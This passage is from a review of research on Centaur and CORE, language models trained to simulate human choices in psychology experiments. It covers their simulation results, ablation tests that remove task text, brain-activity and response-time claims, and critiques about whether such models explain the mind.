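Centaur had predicted the choices in this task better than Llama, but in simulation it showed only a weak reversal, with large differences between runs. In some runs it pressed only the first machine after a few trials, and in others it chose each machine about equally often, as if at random. The instruction-tuned version of Llama reversed more clearly. Its training rewards doing tasks well, which may be why it followed the payouts.

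The comparison data for this task were synthetic, generated by the Rescorla-Wagner model with the same settings as in the earlier worked example. Once this artificial learner's estimates match the true rates, it picks the better machine 82% of the time, and two misses in a row are enough to make it indifferent between the machines. The result therefore can't show how much Centaur's reversals differ from people's in speed or strength. But some of Centaur's runs never reversed, while other studies have found that people do reverse, several trials after the swap.

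For the horizon task, Namazova and colleagues used data from the 31 participants in the original 2014 study. They fitted the Rescorla-Wagner model to 25 participants and tested one-step prediction on the other six, where Centaur and the Rescorla-Wagner model did about equally well. They then simulated the games of all 31 and measured how often a player chose the machine with the higher average payout on each free choice. People choose it less often at the start of a long game than at the start of a short one, while they are still exploring, and more often as the long game goes on. Centaur showed neither this difference between short and long games nor a comparable rise.

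This need not contradict the developers' own result on the same task, because the two groups measured different things. Suppose people's rate of choosing the better machine rises steadily from 65% to 90% over six free choices. A model that chose it 77.5% of the time throughout would have the same average, and so could earn about as much, without showing the change that the task was designed to detect.

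The two results on exploration can also both be right. Centaur could prefer the less familiar machine as much as people do on average, but equally in short and long games, which would produce no horizon effect. The simulations may also have differed in their participants and games. Scoring a single set of simulated sessions with both groups' measures would settle most of this.

The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. Namazova and colleagues used data from 375 students. They fitted a cognitive model to the data from 80% of the students and simulated every model on the card sequences from the other 20%. A perseveration error is repeating a rule after the signal to switch, and a set-loss error is abandoning a rule after the signal to keep it.

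Centaur made substantially more errors of both kinds than people did. On this task, the cognitive model matched people more closely than Centaur did in both simulation and one-step prediction. Centaur may have failed more because the task was unfamiliar than because it had to simulate behavior.

A later study also found card sorting to be Centaur's weak point. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared 97 people with Centaur and three commercial models on short tasks of at most ten trials. In one, players uncover numbered tiles at a cost before judging which of two rows has the higher average. In another, the Iowa gambling task, they draw from four decks of cards with different risks and payouts. For each task, the study computed measures such as how often players repeat a choice after winning. The table gives the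 average gap between models and people in standard deviations (Cohen's d, ignoring its sign), so a lower number means a closer match.

| Model | Uncovering tiles | Iowa gambling task | Card sorting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 3.32 | 0.48 | 1.65 |

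Centaur was closest to people overall, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was closer on card sorting. Errors have little time to build up in ten trials, so Centaur may match people less closely over a full-length session.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), a proposal for automating psychological research, describes data simulated by models like Centaur as often difficult to distinguish from human data. Rmus and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to tell the 97 people from three commercial models and five base models, then applying it to new sessions. It labelled 44% of Centaur's sessions as human, compared with less than 20% for each of the other eight models. The classifier still detected more than half of Centaur's sessions as simulated, although it had never seen Centaur during training.

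Rmus and colleagues also tried training models on whole sessions. Ordinary fine-tuning on human choices, the method behind Centaur, penalises errors on single choices, so nothing in it corrects a small bias that builds up over a session. They added a second penalty:

loss = NLL + λ Σ wₖ ((fₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

Here fₖ is a summary measure computed from a simulated session, such as how often the model repeats its last choice. The mean and standard deviation of that measure in people are μₖ and σₖ, and λ and wₖ are weights. Adding the penalty cut the average gap from 0.40 to 0.22 on the training tasks. On a different task, the gap was 0.66 with the penalty and 0.62 without it. The models learned to match the measures in the penalty, but this didn't make them more human-like in general.

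### CORE and 67 published effects

Three tasks are a small sample, and researchers who pick their own tasks and measures can easily reach opposite conclusions. Binz and Schulz ran a much broader test on CORE. For each experiment, AI agents wrote a program that simulates the task and a script that tests the original paper's main findings. Binz and Schulz then simulated as many participants as the original study had, up to 1,000.

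They counted a finding as reproduced if the simulated data showed a statistically significant effect in the reported direction, or no significant effect where the paper had predicted none. They left out findings that depend on things the simulations can't produce, such as response times or age, and findings that did not appear when they ran the same script on the original human data. This left 67 effects from 47 experiments in 32 studies. CORE reproduced 50 of the 67 effects, or 75%.

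| Domain | Reproduced | Effects that CORE missed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 | None |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 of 11 | Better choices when people also see what the other option would have paid |
| Risky choices and delayed payments | 9 of 13 | Three preferences between options that people learn about by sampling; less risk-taking in a context that encourages loss aversion |
| Planning | 4 of 6 | Model-based learning in one two-step experiment; more of it with clearer instructions |
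| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 | Three benefits of practising one rule at a time; two findings on whether accuracy improves with practice |
| Language and social judgement | 7 of 12 | Two on the meaning of compound words; spotting ungrammatical sentences; the effect of wording on moral dilemmas; the effect of an inferior third product on choices |

Binz and Schulz suggest that CORE did worst on language and social judgement because these tasks draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory, which CORE lacks. They also point out that it has no planning mechanism, which may explain some of its failures on those tasks. In one experiment, CORE did not reproduce the human effect because its accuracy improved over trials in a condition where people's did not.

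Six of the 17 misses were in the right direction but not statistically significant. Binz and Schulz checked how reliable such effects are in people by drawing new samples of the original size from the human data. Some of the effects appeared in only 65–85% of these samples, so even a perfect simulator would miss them 15–35% of the time. The 65–85% figures may be slightly too high, because Binz and Schulz kept only the effects present in the original data, and weak effects that pass such a filter tend to look stronger than they are.

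CORE had been trained on other people's sessions from every experiment in this test. The 75% is therefore evidence that CORE can produce human-like behaviour in familiar experiments, but it doesn't measure how often CORE would correctly predict the result of a new one. The filter checked the analysis scripts but not the simulated tasks, because the human data never passed through the tasks. A mistake in a simulated task could have made CORE miss an effect it would otherwise have shown.

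The reduced versions of CORE show that a model can predict people's next choices well but fail to reproduce many effects when it does the task by itself. Removing forgetting raised the NLL by only 0.023 per choice, but reduced the number of reproduced effects from 50 to 42. The one-layer version predicted people's next choices better than Centaur on the Psych-201 test, but reproduced only 22 effects. These were mostly simple preferences, and the model lost most of the effects that require learning during the experiment.

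### What counts as a match

Whether a simulation succeeds depends on how strictly the researcher compares it with people. The most lenient standard is whether it gets the direction of an effect right. CORE's score on this standard rises from 50 to 56 of the 67 effects, but random guessing would get about half of them right.

Statistical significance is stricter, but it depends on the number of participants. Simulating as many participants as the original study had, as Binz and Schulz did up to their limit, makes the comparison fairer, but the result still depends heavily on chance. If the true effect is 0.4 standard deviations and a study compares two groups of 50, a perfect simulator will find a significant result only about half the time. Under the rule for null effects, by contrast, a simulator can pass because its results are noisy.

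General-purpose language models also do fairly well on direction and significance. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that in large replication studies by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of published main effects, but only 46–63% of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The horizon effect is such an interaction, because the number of choices left changes how strongly people prefer the less familiar machine. GPT-4 also tended to produce larger effects than people did, and sometimes produced significant effects where the original studies had none. These percentages aren't comparable with CORE's 75%, because the experiments and the rules for selecting effects differ.

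Effect size matters most to someone planning a study. A common rule of thumb is that each of two groups needs about 16/d² participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. If a simulation gives d = 0.6, the researcher will recruit 45 people per group. If the real effect is 0.3, the study needs 178 per group, and with 45 it has only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

Because language models tend to exaggerate effects, some researchers suggest using simulations only for relative comparisons, such as finding the most promising of several interventions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that these rankings are less precise than they look, and that researchers can measure the imprecision only by comparing simulated results with human ones. It suggests that laboratories routinely publish both.

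Matching the average is not enough if the spread between people is wrong. Suppose half of a group always repeats a choice after a win and the other half never does, while every simulated participant repeats half the time. The averages are identical, so Cohen's d is 0. Rmus and colleagues therefore also report the energy distance,

2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

where X and X′ are two randomly chosen people, Y and Y′ are two simulated participants, and E is the average over many draws. In this example it is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. It is 0 only if the two distributions are the same. On this measure, Centaur scored 0.03 on uncovering tiles, close to a perfect match, but 0.52 on the Iowa gambling task and 0.56 on card sorting.

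A researcher who uses simulated data to look for theories may be able to accept a weaker match with human choices. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* describes a program that designed experiments to separate two rival theories, ran each experiment on 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and rewrote the theory that fitted worse. After 25 cycles, the researchers tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people, scoring each theory by the squared error in its predictions of the share of people who chose each option.

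The better of the two theories had an error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 for take-the-best and 0.161 for tallying, which counts how many attributes favour each option. When the program had run on real participants instead, the best theory had an error of 0.018, but that theory had been developed from the same ten experiments. The square roots of the errors give a typical error in the share of about 14 percentage points for the theory found with Centaur and 33 for take-the-best.

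For this purpose, Centaur only had to correctly predict the choices on which the rival theories disagreed. The trials gave no feedback and weren't linked, so an early mistake couldn't affect later choices. The paper recommends switching to human participants once the rival theories make similar predictions, or once the new experiments move too far from the simulator's training data.

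## Removing the task to see whether the score survives

A model can score well on a transcript while making little use of the task. To check for this, a researcher deletes something the participants needed, such as the payouts in a bandit task, and scores the model again on the same choices. If the score hardly changes, most of it came from the remaining text. Deleting the whole task leaves only the person's earlier choices.

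Researchers who test language models on reading have used this kind of check for years. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) gives the example of multiple-choice tests in which "all of the above" is often the right answer. Models trained on such tests learn to pick that option even when it is wrong. In a psychology transcript, the corresponding cue is a person's habit of repeating or alternating choices.

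### What a habit gives away

Suppose someone plays two machines for ten rounds:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | A | A | A |
| Payout | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the second row, a model can still use the person's tendency to repeat the last choice, which happens on seven of the nine trials after the first. A rule that always gives a repeat a probability of 0.8 scores 0.531 on those nine choices, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The section on simulation showed that this type of rule is useless for generating choices on its own. Someone who alternated between A and B would be just as easy to predict.

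With the payouts, the person is much easier to predict, because they stayed after every win and switched after every miss. A rule that gives this pattern a probability of 0.9 scores 0.105. Measured as improvement over guessing, 28% of that score would remain without the payouts, although this rule uses a payout on every trial. Even this 28% partly reflects the payouts, since the person stayed so often because the machines kept paying.

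People also tend to repeat choices simply because they have made them before. Neuroscience News reports on a study led by Stefan Kiebel at TU Dresden, which drew on nine new experiments and six existing datasets. Participants came to prefer the options they had chosen more often, and later rated them as better. A model that predicts repeats therefore partly captures a real human tendency. The problem arises when a researcher takes the resulting score as evidence that the model has captured how people learn from payouts or weigh a lottery.

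### Two critiques of Centaur

Xie and Zhu (2025) were the first to run this check on Centaur, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. In one experiment, people search among 30 options with related payouts. Xie and Zhu removed the explanation of the task, the reward structure and all the feedback, leaving the list of options, a marker for each block of trials and the choices. In another, people judge a quantity from several cues and answer with one of nine numbers. Xie and Zhu removed the cues, leaving only a string of numbers. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did.

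Xie and Zhu also kept the task and removed the person's earlier choices. This test suits experiments in which each trial is independent of the others, such as choices between products rated by experts. On these tasks, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices, and that it may have learned a shortcut that ignores the task.

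The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is good, and it fits Binz and colleagues' own finding that Centaur lost its lead over rival models on lotteries and delayed payments without access to the person's other responses. But Centaur still got about halfway to the estimated noise ceiling, which it could only have done by using the offers. A model can therefore use the task even if its lead depends on the person's history.

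Liu and Ding went further, on the four tasks where Centaur had shown the largest advantage. They tried three changes to the transcripts:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the text of every trial.
- They deleted everything except the choices, leaving only a column of bracketed keys.
- They replaced the instructions with a false one, an order always to answer J whatever else the text said.

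With the instructions deleted or replaced, Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks and beat Llama, which had the full text, on two. With only the choices, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two tasks. But in every case it did significantly worse than with the original transcript. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

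The cognitive models make a poor yardstick here. Oh and Gobet list the published scores for the four tasks with the full text (lower is better):

| Task | Chance | Cognitive model | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with 30 related options | 3.40 | 2.76 | 2.45 | 1.83 |
| Judging a quantity from cues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Gardening | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Several related reward tasks | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

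On the gardening task, a coin flip beats the cognitive model by 0.22, so a version of Centaur with no information could beat it too. In the last row, the cognitive model is only 0.06 better than guessing. Because Liu and Ding chose the tasks with the largest gaps between Centaur and the cognitive models, they were likely to get weak cognitive models. Comparing Centaur's score on each reduced transcript with chance would have been more informative. The gardening result is also less secure than the others, because Centaur scored 0.49, almost the same as Llama, when Oh and Gobet reran it with newer software.

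### Does Centaur ignore the instructions?

A model that understands the task can still score better than chance once the instructions, or everything but the choices, have been removed, because what a person does can depend on what they did before. In the ten-trial example, even a perfect predictor would use the person's tendency to repeat if it had nothing else, and would score better than chance. Liu and Ding instead reason that a model that understood the task would fall to about chance, which would be right for an exam, where the correct answer depends on the question.

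Deleting the instructions also removes less information than it seems to. In the gardening task, each trial describes the tree's leaves and branches, names the garden, and gives the key the person pressed and the points they got. After a rejection, it adds how many points the person would have got by planting the tree. A reader without the instructions would work out the game within a few trials. Liu and Ding introduced the false instruction to deal with this problem.

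But the false instruction tests obedience, and Centaur's job is to predict somebody else. Suppose that a model starts out 90% sure that the participant will obey the order, that obedient people press J 99% of the time, and that everyone else presses it half the time. If the participant presses another key, the odds of obedience fall from 9 to 1 to

9 × (0.01 / 0.5) = 0.18 to 1

or about 15%. After a second such press, they are below 1%. The recorded participants never saw this order, so a good predictor should soon disregard it. In the cue-judgement task, where the answers are numbers, every response contradicts it. Liu and Ding's result is what we would expect both from a model that can't read instructions and from one that reads them and then notices that the participant isn't following them.

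Only the first choice separates the two, because the transcript does not yet contain any evidence about what the participant does. An average over the whole session gives that choice almost no weight.

Centaur scored lower than it did on the original transcripts, which is direct evidence that it uses some of what Liu and Ding removed. They acknowledge that it remains sensitive to context, and suggest that the original transcripts may have helped because they resemble its training data. This is plausible, and the same problem affects every test of this type. A model trained on complete transcripts may do worse on an incomplete one because it has lost information, or because the text differs from its training data.

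Ding told Live Science, for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the work was meant to separate performing well from performing well for the right reasons, not to deny Centaur's value. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, said in the article that the work did not refute the wider programme, because it covered only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the text intact. But he thought Liu and Ding had done "enough to shift the burden of proof". Centaur's developers had not responded to Live Science's questions about the findings when the article appeared.

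The article reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers when given a false instruction to choose option A. In the paper, the instruction is to choose J, and the score measures agreement with people's choices, including their mistakes.

Ding calls the problem overfitting and compares it to a student who has learned tricks for guessing exam answers. Centaur's good results on held-out participants would normally be evidence against overfitting, but Ding argues that this test can't reveal a reliance on habits, because new participants in the same experiments have the same habits as the old ones. This concern is separate from memorised data, since habits can help predict choices that no model has seen. New tasks are a better check, but people repeat their earlier choices in those too.

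### Masking the content of each trial

Oh and Gobet ran the widest test of this kind, on 27 Psych-101 experiments and eight models they had fine-tuned. They tested two versions of the shortcut claim. The stronger version is that the model uses only the person's past choices. The weaker version is that the model also uses the layout of the trials to find its place, but ignores the meaning of the lines.

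To separate them, they removed information in steps. They first deleted the instructions. Then they cut the instructions to a list of the available responses and replaced the details of each trial with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points", which kept the layout but removed the content. Finally, they deleted everything but the choices and the list of responses.

| Transcript | Share of improvement over chance retained |
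|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Content replaced by placeholders | −0.12 |
| Choices and list of responses only | −0.26 |

In a two-option experiment where a model scores 0.40 on the complete transcript, these shares would correspond to scores of about 0.45 without instructions, 0.73 with placeholders and 0.77 with only the choices. Deleting the instructions hurts performance only slightly, as Liu and Ding also found. Replacing the stimuli and feedback with placeholders causes about three quarters of the total decline. If these models mainly followed habits or the layout, they would have performed much better with the placeholders.

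The negative averages can be misleading because the measure has no lower limit, so a few very bad scores can outweigh many modest positive ones. Only six of the 27 experiments fell below chance. If the other 21 still averaged 0.3 with only the choices, the six would have to average about −2.2 to produce the overall figure of −0.26. Some of the score therefore probably survived in most of the experiments, including the two where Xie and Zhu had deleted the task. The order of the four conditions is more reliable than the averages, since the score fell at every step in 18 of the 27 experiments.

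A score below chance also doesn't mean the choices contain no information. A model trained on complete transcripts has learned to make confident predictions from payouts and stimuli. Without them, it may still make confident predictions that are wrong, which greatly increases its NLL. To find out how much the choices alone can predict, Oh and Gobet would have had to fine-tune a model on transcripts that contain only choices.

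The test leaves out memory experiments because people in them have to recall the stimulus, so replacing "APPLE" with "a word" destroys the task. It therefore can't show whether a model predicts memory errors from the items themselves or from a general pattern of errors.

They also shuffled the order of a person's earlier trials 50 times before each prediction and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. The fine-tuned models' predictions hardly changed in the odd-one-out task, where the trials are independent, but changed a good deal in the delayed-payment task, where each offer depends on the previous answer. Both results are what we should see if a model understands the tasks, but the odd-one-out result is weak evidence of that, because a model that ignored the earlier trials would produce it too.

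### Answers to questions about code

All these tests used experiments from Centaur's training data. In July 2026, Lehmen and colleagues applied the same idea to the nine studies of how programmers understand code, none of which Centaur had trained on. Depending on the study, participants typed what a short program would print, rated how readable the code was, or looked for errors. Centaur's average NLL was 1.63 and Llama's was 1.85. Centaur did better in seven studies, slightly worse in one, and about the same in the other.

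To find out why, Lehmen and colleagues divided each transcript into the code, the task description (with the questions and answer options), and the earlier tasks with the person's answers. They scored both models on all eight combinations of these parts, from the complete text to no text. They tested combinations because two parts can contain the same information. If the description and the earlier answers both show that ratings run from 1 to 5, deleting either one lowers the score only a little, and the full effect appears only when both are deleted. This happened in four of the nine studies, where scores were worst when only the code was left.

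In the other five, both models did far worse without the code, while deleting either of the other parts made little difference. Four of these asked people to work out a program's output, and the fifth included gaps to fill in. Earlier answers help little with such questions, so a model has to use the program.

The next table gives Centaur's advantage over Llama across all the responses, as an effect size:

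| Part removed | Centaur's advantage (d) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17 |
| Earlier tasks and answers | 0.43 |
| Code | 0.13 |
| Task description | 0.13 |

Removing the earlier answers hurt Llama more than Centaur, while removing the code or the description hurt Centaur slightly more. Lehmen and colleagues conclude that Centaur's advantage comes mainly from using the task better, and that Llama relies more on patterns in people's answers. This is nearly the opposite of what the two critiques suggest, since fine-tuning seems to have made the model less dependent on a person's earlier answers.

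The changes from 0.17 to 0.13 are small, though, and earlier answers show the answer format and the programmer's skill as well as habits. Centaur had learned the usual format in training, while Llama had to get it from the transcript, so Llama would depend more on the earlier answers even if neither model used the habits. Nearly half of all responses also come from a single study, in which people rated how readable code was. It was one of the two studies where removing the earlier answers had the strongest effect.

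With everything removed, Centaur's advantage over Llama grew sharply. Lehmen and colleagues trace this to six studies in which most answers were a single character. Psych-101 contains many such answers, so Centaur gives them high probability even when the text contains no useful information. This is another case of the problem with scoring over the full vocabulary, and scoring only the allowed answers would remove most of it.

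### Controls for a more careful test

A better study would begin with a habit baseline. For each experiment, the researcher would fit a simple rule that predicts a person's choices from only their earlier ones, using measures such as how often they have picked each option and how often they repeat a choice. The researcher would then test both this rule and a language model on new participants and report how much better the language model does. Beating a cognitive model that does worse than a coin flip doesn't show that a language model can improve on the habit rule.

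The researcher should also fine-tune a separate model on each reduced version of the transcripts, so that each model is tested on the kind of text it was trained on. This would be impractical with a model as large as Centaur, but Oh and Gobet's smallest models are quick enough to train. The difference in score between a model trained on complete transcripts and one trained only on choices would estimate how much predictive information the task adds. Every reduced version should keep the original layout, and the versions should include both single deletions and combinations. Scores should cover only the allowed answers, and Llama should get the same reduced texts as Centaur.

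Changing information can reveal more than deleting it. If the researcher changes the payout on trial 3 of the ten-trial session from 0 to 1, a model that follows payouts should give a higher probability to the same choice on trial 4. A fair test of instructions needs people who read different ones and behaved differently as a result, as in one of the two-step experiments in the CORE simulations, where clearer instructions led people to plan more. The researcher could swap the two groups' instructions, leave every trial unchanged, and see whether the predictions get worse. Unlike the order always to answer J, both sets are instructions that real participants followed.

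The scores should also be broken down by type of trial, because an average over all trials favours rules that predict habitual choices. In the ten-trial session, the rule that expects repeats does well on seven of the nine choices and badly on trials 4 and 8, where the person switched after a miss. On those two trials it scores 1.609, much worse than guessing, while the rule that uses payouts scores 0.105.

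## What a good fit says about the mind

A model could pass every test described so far and still reach its predictions in a completely different way from how people choose. Psychologists disagree about how much that matters. Binz and colleagues regard accurate prediction across many tasks as a step towards a theory of the mind. Their critics think it leads only to a model of behaviour, not of thinking.

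### The case for Centaur

Binz and colleagues begin their argument with Centaur's breadth. Cognitive scientists once proposed a "cognitive decathlon", in which researchers would judge rival models of the mind on their combined results across ten experiments. Binz and colleagues count their 160 experiments as sixteen decathlons and report that Centaur won them all. However, some of its rivals were weak, as the comparison with cognitive models showed. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that none of the rivals came from a cognitive architecture such as ACT-R, a type of framework that psychologists designed to cover many tasks.

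Binz and colleagues see turning Centaur into a theory as the next step, and suggest examining its internal workings for ideas about how people process information. To show that these workings might be worth examining, they tested Centaur on response times and brain activity, which it had not been trained to predict.

For response times, they relied on Hick's law, which says that people respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose:

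response time = a + b × entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. It is 0.693 for a 50–50 prediction and 0.325 for a 90–10 one. If response time is predicted as a + b × entropy, with a at 400 milliseconds and b at 300, the predicted times are 608 and 498 milliseconds. Binz and colleagues took nearly four million response times from Psych-101 and measured how much of their variance each model's entropies could account for.

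| Source of the entropies | Preprint (2024) | Published paper (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Llama | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Cognitive models | 0.38 | 0.77 |

In the published version, the regression used logarithms of the times and entropies, and every figure rose. These figures are conditional R² values, which also include variance that the regression assigns to differences between groups in the data, such as fast and slow participants. Much of the 0.87 may therefore have little to do with entropy, so the gaps between models are more informative. Centaur's lead over the cognitive models fell from 0.20 to 0.10.

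Centaur's entropies tracked people's response times better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues object that this test adds nothing to the choice results, because entropy is computed entirely from the choice probabilities, and a model that got those right would get the entropies right too. That is true, but the test still has some value. In a learning task, researchers can't easily repeat a situation to see how undecided a person was, and a slow response is a separate sign of indecision.

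But the test can't reveal which process takes up the time. The four explanations that Feng and colleagues compared in the horizon task gave identical choice curves. Entropy depends only on choice probabilities, so all four would give the same entropy and the same predicted response times.

### Brain activity

The brain results come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. In an earlier study, 94 people each made 300 choices in the two-step task in a scanner. Binz and colleagues gave Centaur the same sessions as text and recorded its internal numbers before each choice and after each payout. For every participant and brain region, they fitted a regression on two blocks of the session to predict the brain signal from these numbers, then tested it on the third block. Centaur's numbers predicted brain activity better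 than Llama's at each layer they compared.

The quantities inside a cognitive model did much worse than Centaur's internal numbers. But a cognitive model has only a handful of them, whereas the regressions for Centaur could use enough components to cover 95% of the variation in its internal numbers.

The second analysis used scans of five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences, a task unlike any in Psych-101. Pooled over layers, Centaur's correlation with brain activity was 0.007 higher than Llama's (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), but the difference was not significant at any single layer. In the preprint, Binz and colleagues described this as a marginal increase that highlighted the model's ability to generalise. In the published paper, they aimed only to show that fine-tuning on experiments had left the match with brain activity intact.

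Orr and colleagues doubt that either result reveals a similarity between Centaur and the brain. The researchers fitted a separate regression for every person and region, and a regression can extract information from numbers that don't resemble neural activity. This can't explain Centaur's lead over Llama, since Llama's numbers went through the same procedure. Fine-tuning must have added some information related to brain activity. That information could just be about the task, such as which ship the person favours or how surprising a payout was. Brain regions involved in the choice would correlate with it however the model computed it.

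Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that high correlations with brain data are easy to get. They gave general-purpose language models an example of activity levels in 14 brain regions and asked them to write 14 such numbers at each decision. The correlation with the real pattern averaged 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.86 for GPT-5.1, compared with a peak of about 0.37 for Centaur.

Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that these figures measure different things. Their figures compare regions with one another at a single moment. If some regions are always more active than others, a model could score highly by copying the example 300 times without predicting any change from trial to trial. Binz and colleagues instead computed a correlation for each region and averaged over regions, so copying the example would not help. The new result is good reason to distrust correlations across regions, but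 it does not undermine the correlation reported for Centaur.

### Whether Centaur could fit anything

Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur can't lead to a theory of cognition because it proposes no mechanism. They think a theory has to rule out some behavior. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to recall events more easily as time passes. If people did behave this way, ACT-R would fail, but Orr and colleagues expect a model like Centaur could learn the pattern as readily as any other.

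They ran no experiment to check this, but it is plausible. Suppose that people in a two-armed bandit stayed with a machine after every miss and switched after every win. The plain Rescorla-Wagner model raises its estimate of a machine after a win, so it could do little better than guessing, which gives an NLL of about 0.693. A language model fine-tuned on these people could learn to give each of their choices a probability of 0.9 and score 0.105. Because the Rescorla-Wagner model can't fit every pattern, a good fit to real people is better evidence for its assumptions.

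This argument is about what fine-tuning could produce. Centaur already makes definite predictions, and some are wrong. For instance, it made far more errors than people in the card-sorting test. "Not even wrong" is therefore unfair to its predictions, but Orr and colleagues raise a better question about what a failure would disprove. The fault could lie in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the Transformer design or any of 70 billion parameters. By contrast, when the tie-breaking rule for product ratings failed, researchers could identify the assumption to change because it was explicit.

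Orr and colleagues also call Centaur's breadth partly an illusion. They argue that it performs a single task, predicting the next token, and appears general because every experiment has been converted into text. The CORE results are evidence that the text format alone doesn't explain this breadth. The one-layer version was given the same transcripts as the full model but reproduced fewer than half as many published effects.

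They are right, though, that nobody has tested whether people given the written versions of the Psych-101 experiments behave as participants did in the originals. Their proposal for doing so is only half serious, since participants in the go/no-go task would first have to read about 135,000 trials of other people's data. A simpler version would give people only the instructions and stimuli from the transcript. In the odd-one-out task, this would show how much people's choices change when they see the names of objects instead of photographs, and so whether Centaur is predicting choices in the task that people did.

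### Similar output from different mechanisms

Da Pelo and colleagues call inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like output the "ascription fallacy". Centaur and CORE show why this inference is unsafe. Each predicted held-out human choices from its own dataset well, but Centaur applies 70 billion parameters to the whole transcript, while CORE looks things up in a small, fading memory, so at least one of them must work differently from people.

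As a remedy, they propose judging models on more than performance, using a scoring system called the Minimal Cognitive Grid. For the two-step task, they gave Centaur these scores:

| Part of the score | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Structure: whether it works as theories say people do | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Generality: the range of abilities it covers | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Performance: how closely its behaviour matches people's | 0.25 | 0.96 |
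| Total | | 0.42 |

The structure score covers four requirements: learning from each outcome, planning the first choice from the known routes, holding information until the payout, and having a limited memory. Da Pelo and colleagues credited Centaur only with holding information until the payout. Changing the weights by 30% produced total scores between 0.32 and 0.51.

The more important uncertainty is in the yes-or-no judgements. Centaur failed the learning requirement because its parameters stay fixed during a session. But the learning rate in a typical Rescorla-Wagner model also stays fixed, and only the value estimates change. Centaur's internal numbers change too as payouts appear in the text, and some of them might serve as value estimates. Da Pelo and colleagues based their judgement on Centaur's design and training, so they can't rule this out. They also scored no other model, so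 there is nothing to compare the 0.42 with.

Da Pelo and colleagues then tested whether ordinary language models could match Centaur's fit on the two-step task. Five models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 (lower is better), close to Centaur's published 0.51 and better than the cognitive model's 0.61. But for each trial, the models could look up which planet each ship would reach and which aliens had treasure, while participants had to guess. When they withheld the current trial's rewards, the scores of the two models they retested rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 of a coin flip.

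They also scored the models in an unusual way, estimating each probability by asking a model the same question 150 times at temperature 0. At that setting a model should return its most probable answer almost every time, so the counts don't estimate the model's own probabilities. The experiment is poor evidence that Centaur's fit is easy to match, but the argument about mechanisms doesn't depend on it.

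### Superhuman memory and reaction times

The best-known evidence that Centaur works differently from people comes from Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Kritik Bakis' reprint of a *Science* news article, reports that they tested the version Centaur's developers released with the preprint. It could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* also credits the tests to Bowers's group.

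The memory result is more damaging. Centaur had evidently learned something from the digit-span task in Psych-101 about the mistakes people make with rows of ordinary length. But the digits stay in its text, so nothing in its design makes recall fail as the row gets longer. A model of people should predict that almost everyone will go wrong early in a row of 256 digits. If Centaur copies the row correctly, its prediction is wrong for nearly everybody, even though the task is easy to describe in words.

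As Orr and colleagues point out, any response time that Centaur gives, like the "753.0ms" in a go/no-go transcript, is predicted text and doesn't measure how long anything took. Centaur's training didn't score these numbers, so it did little to make them accurate. A response time of 1 millisecond is still a bad simulation, because no person could respond that fast. But it has little bearing on how well Centaur predicts choices, or on the Hick's law result, which uses entropies instead of written times.

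Further fine-tuning could probably remove both faults. Centaur would learn to predict failure if it were trained on enough transcripts of people failing at long lists. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that even then it would be unclear what psychologists had learned. A theory in which human memory is limited predicts the failure without those transcripts and explains why it happens.

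### Matching the evidence to the aim

Much of this dispute is about explanation, and some critics are happy to use such models for other purposes. Orr and colleagues recommend that Centaur's developers drop their theoretical ambitions and improve its predictions for practical uses, such as tailoring help to individuals in medicine or disaster response. Musslick (2025) argues that an opaque simulator can be a valuable synthetic participant even if nobody understands how it works. Each purpose needs different evidence:

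| Aim | Evidence needed | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
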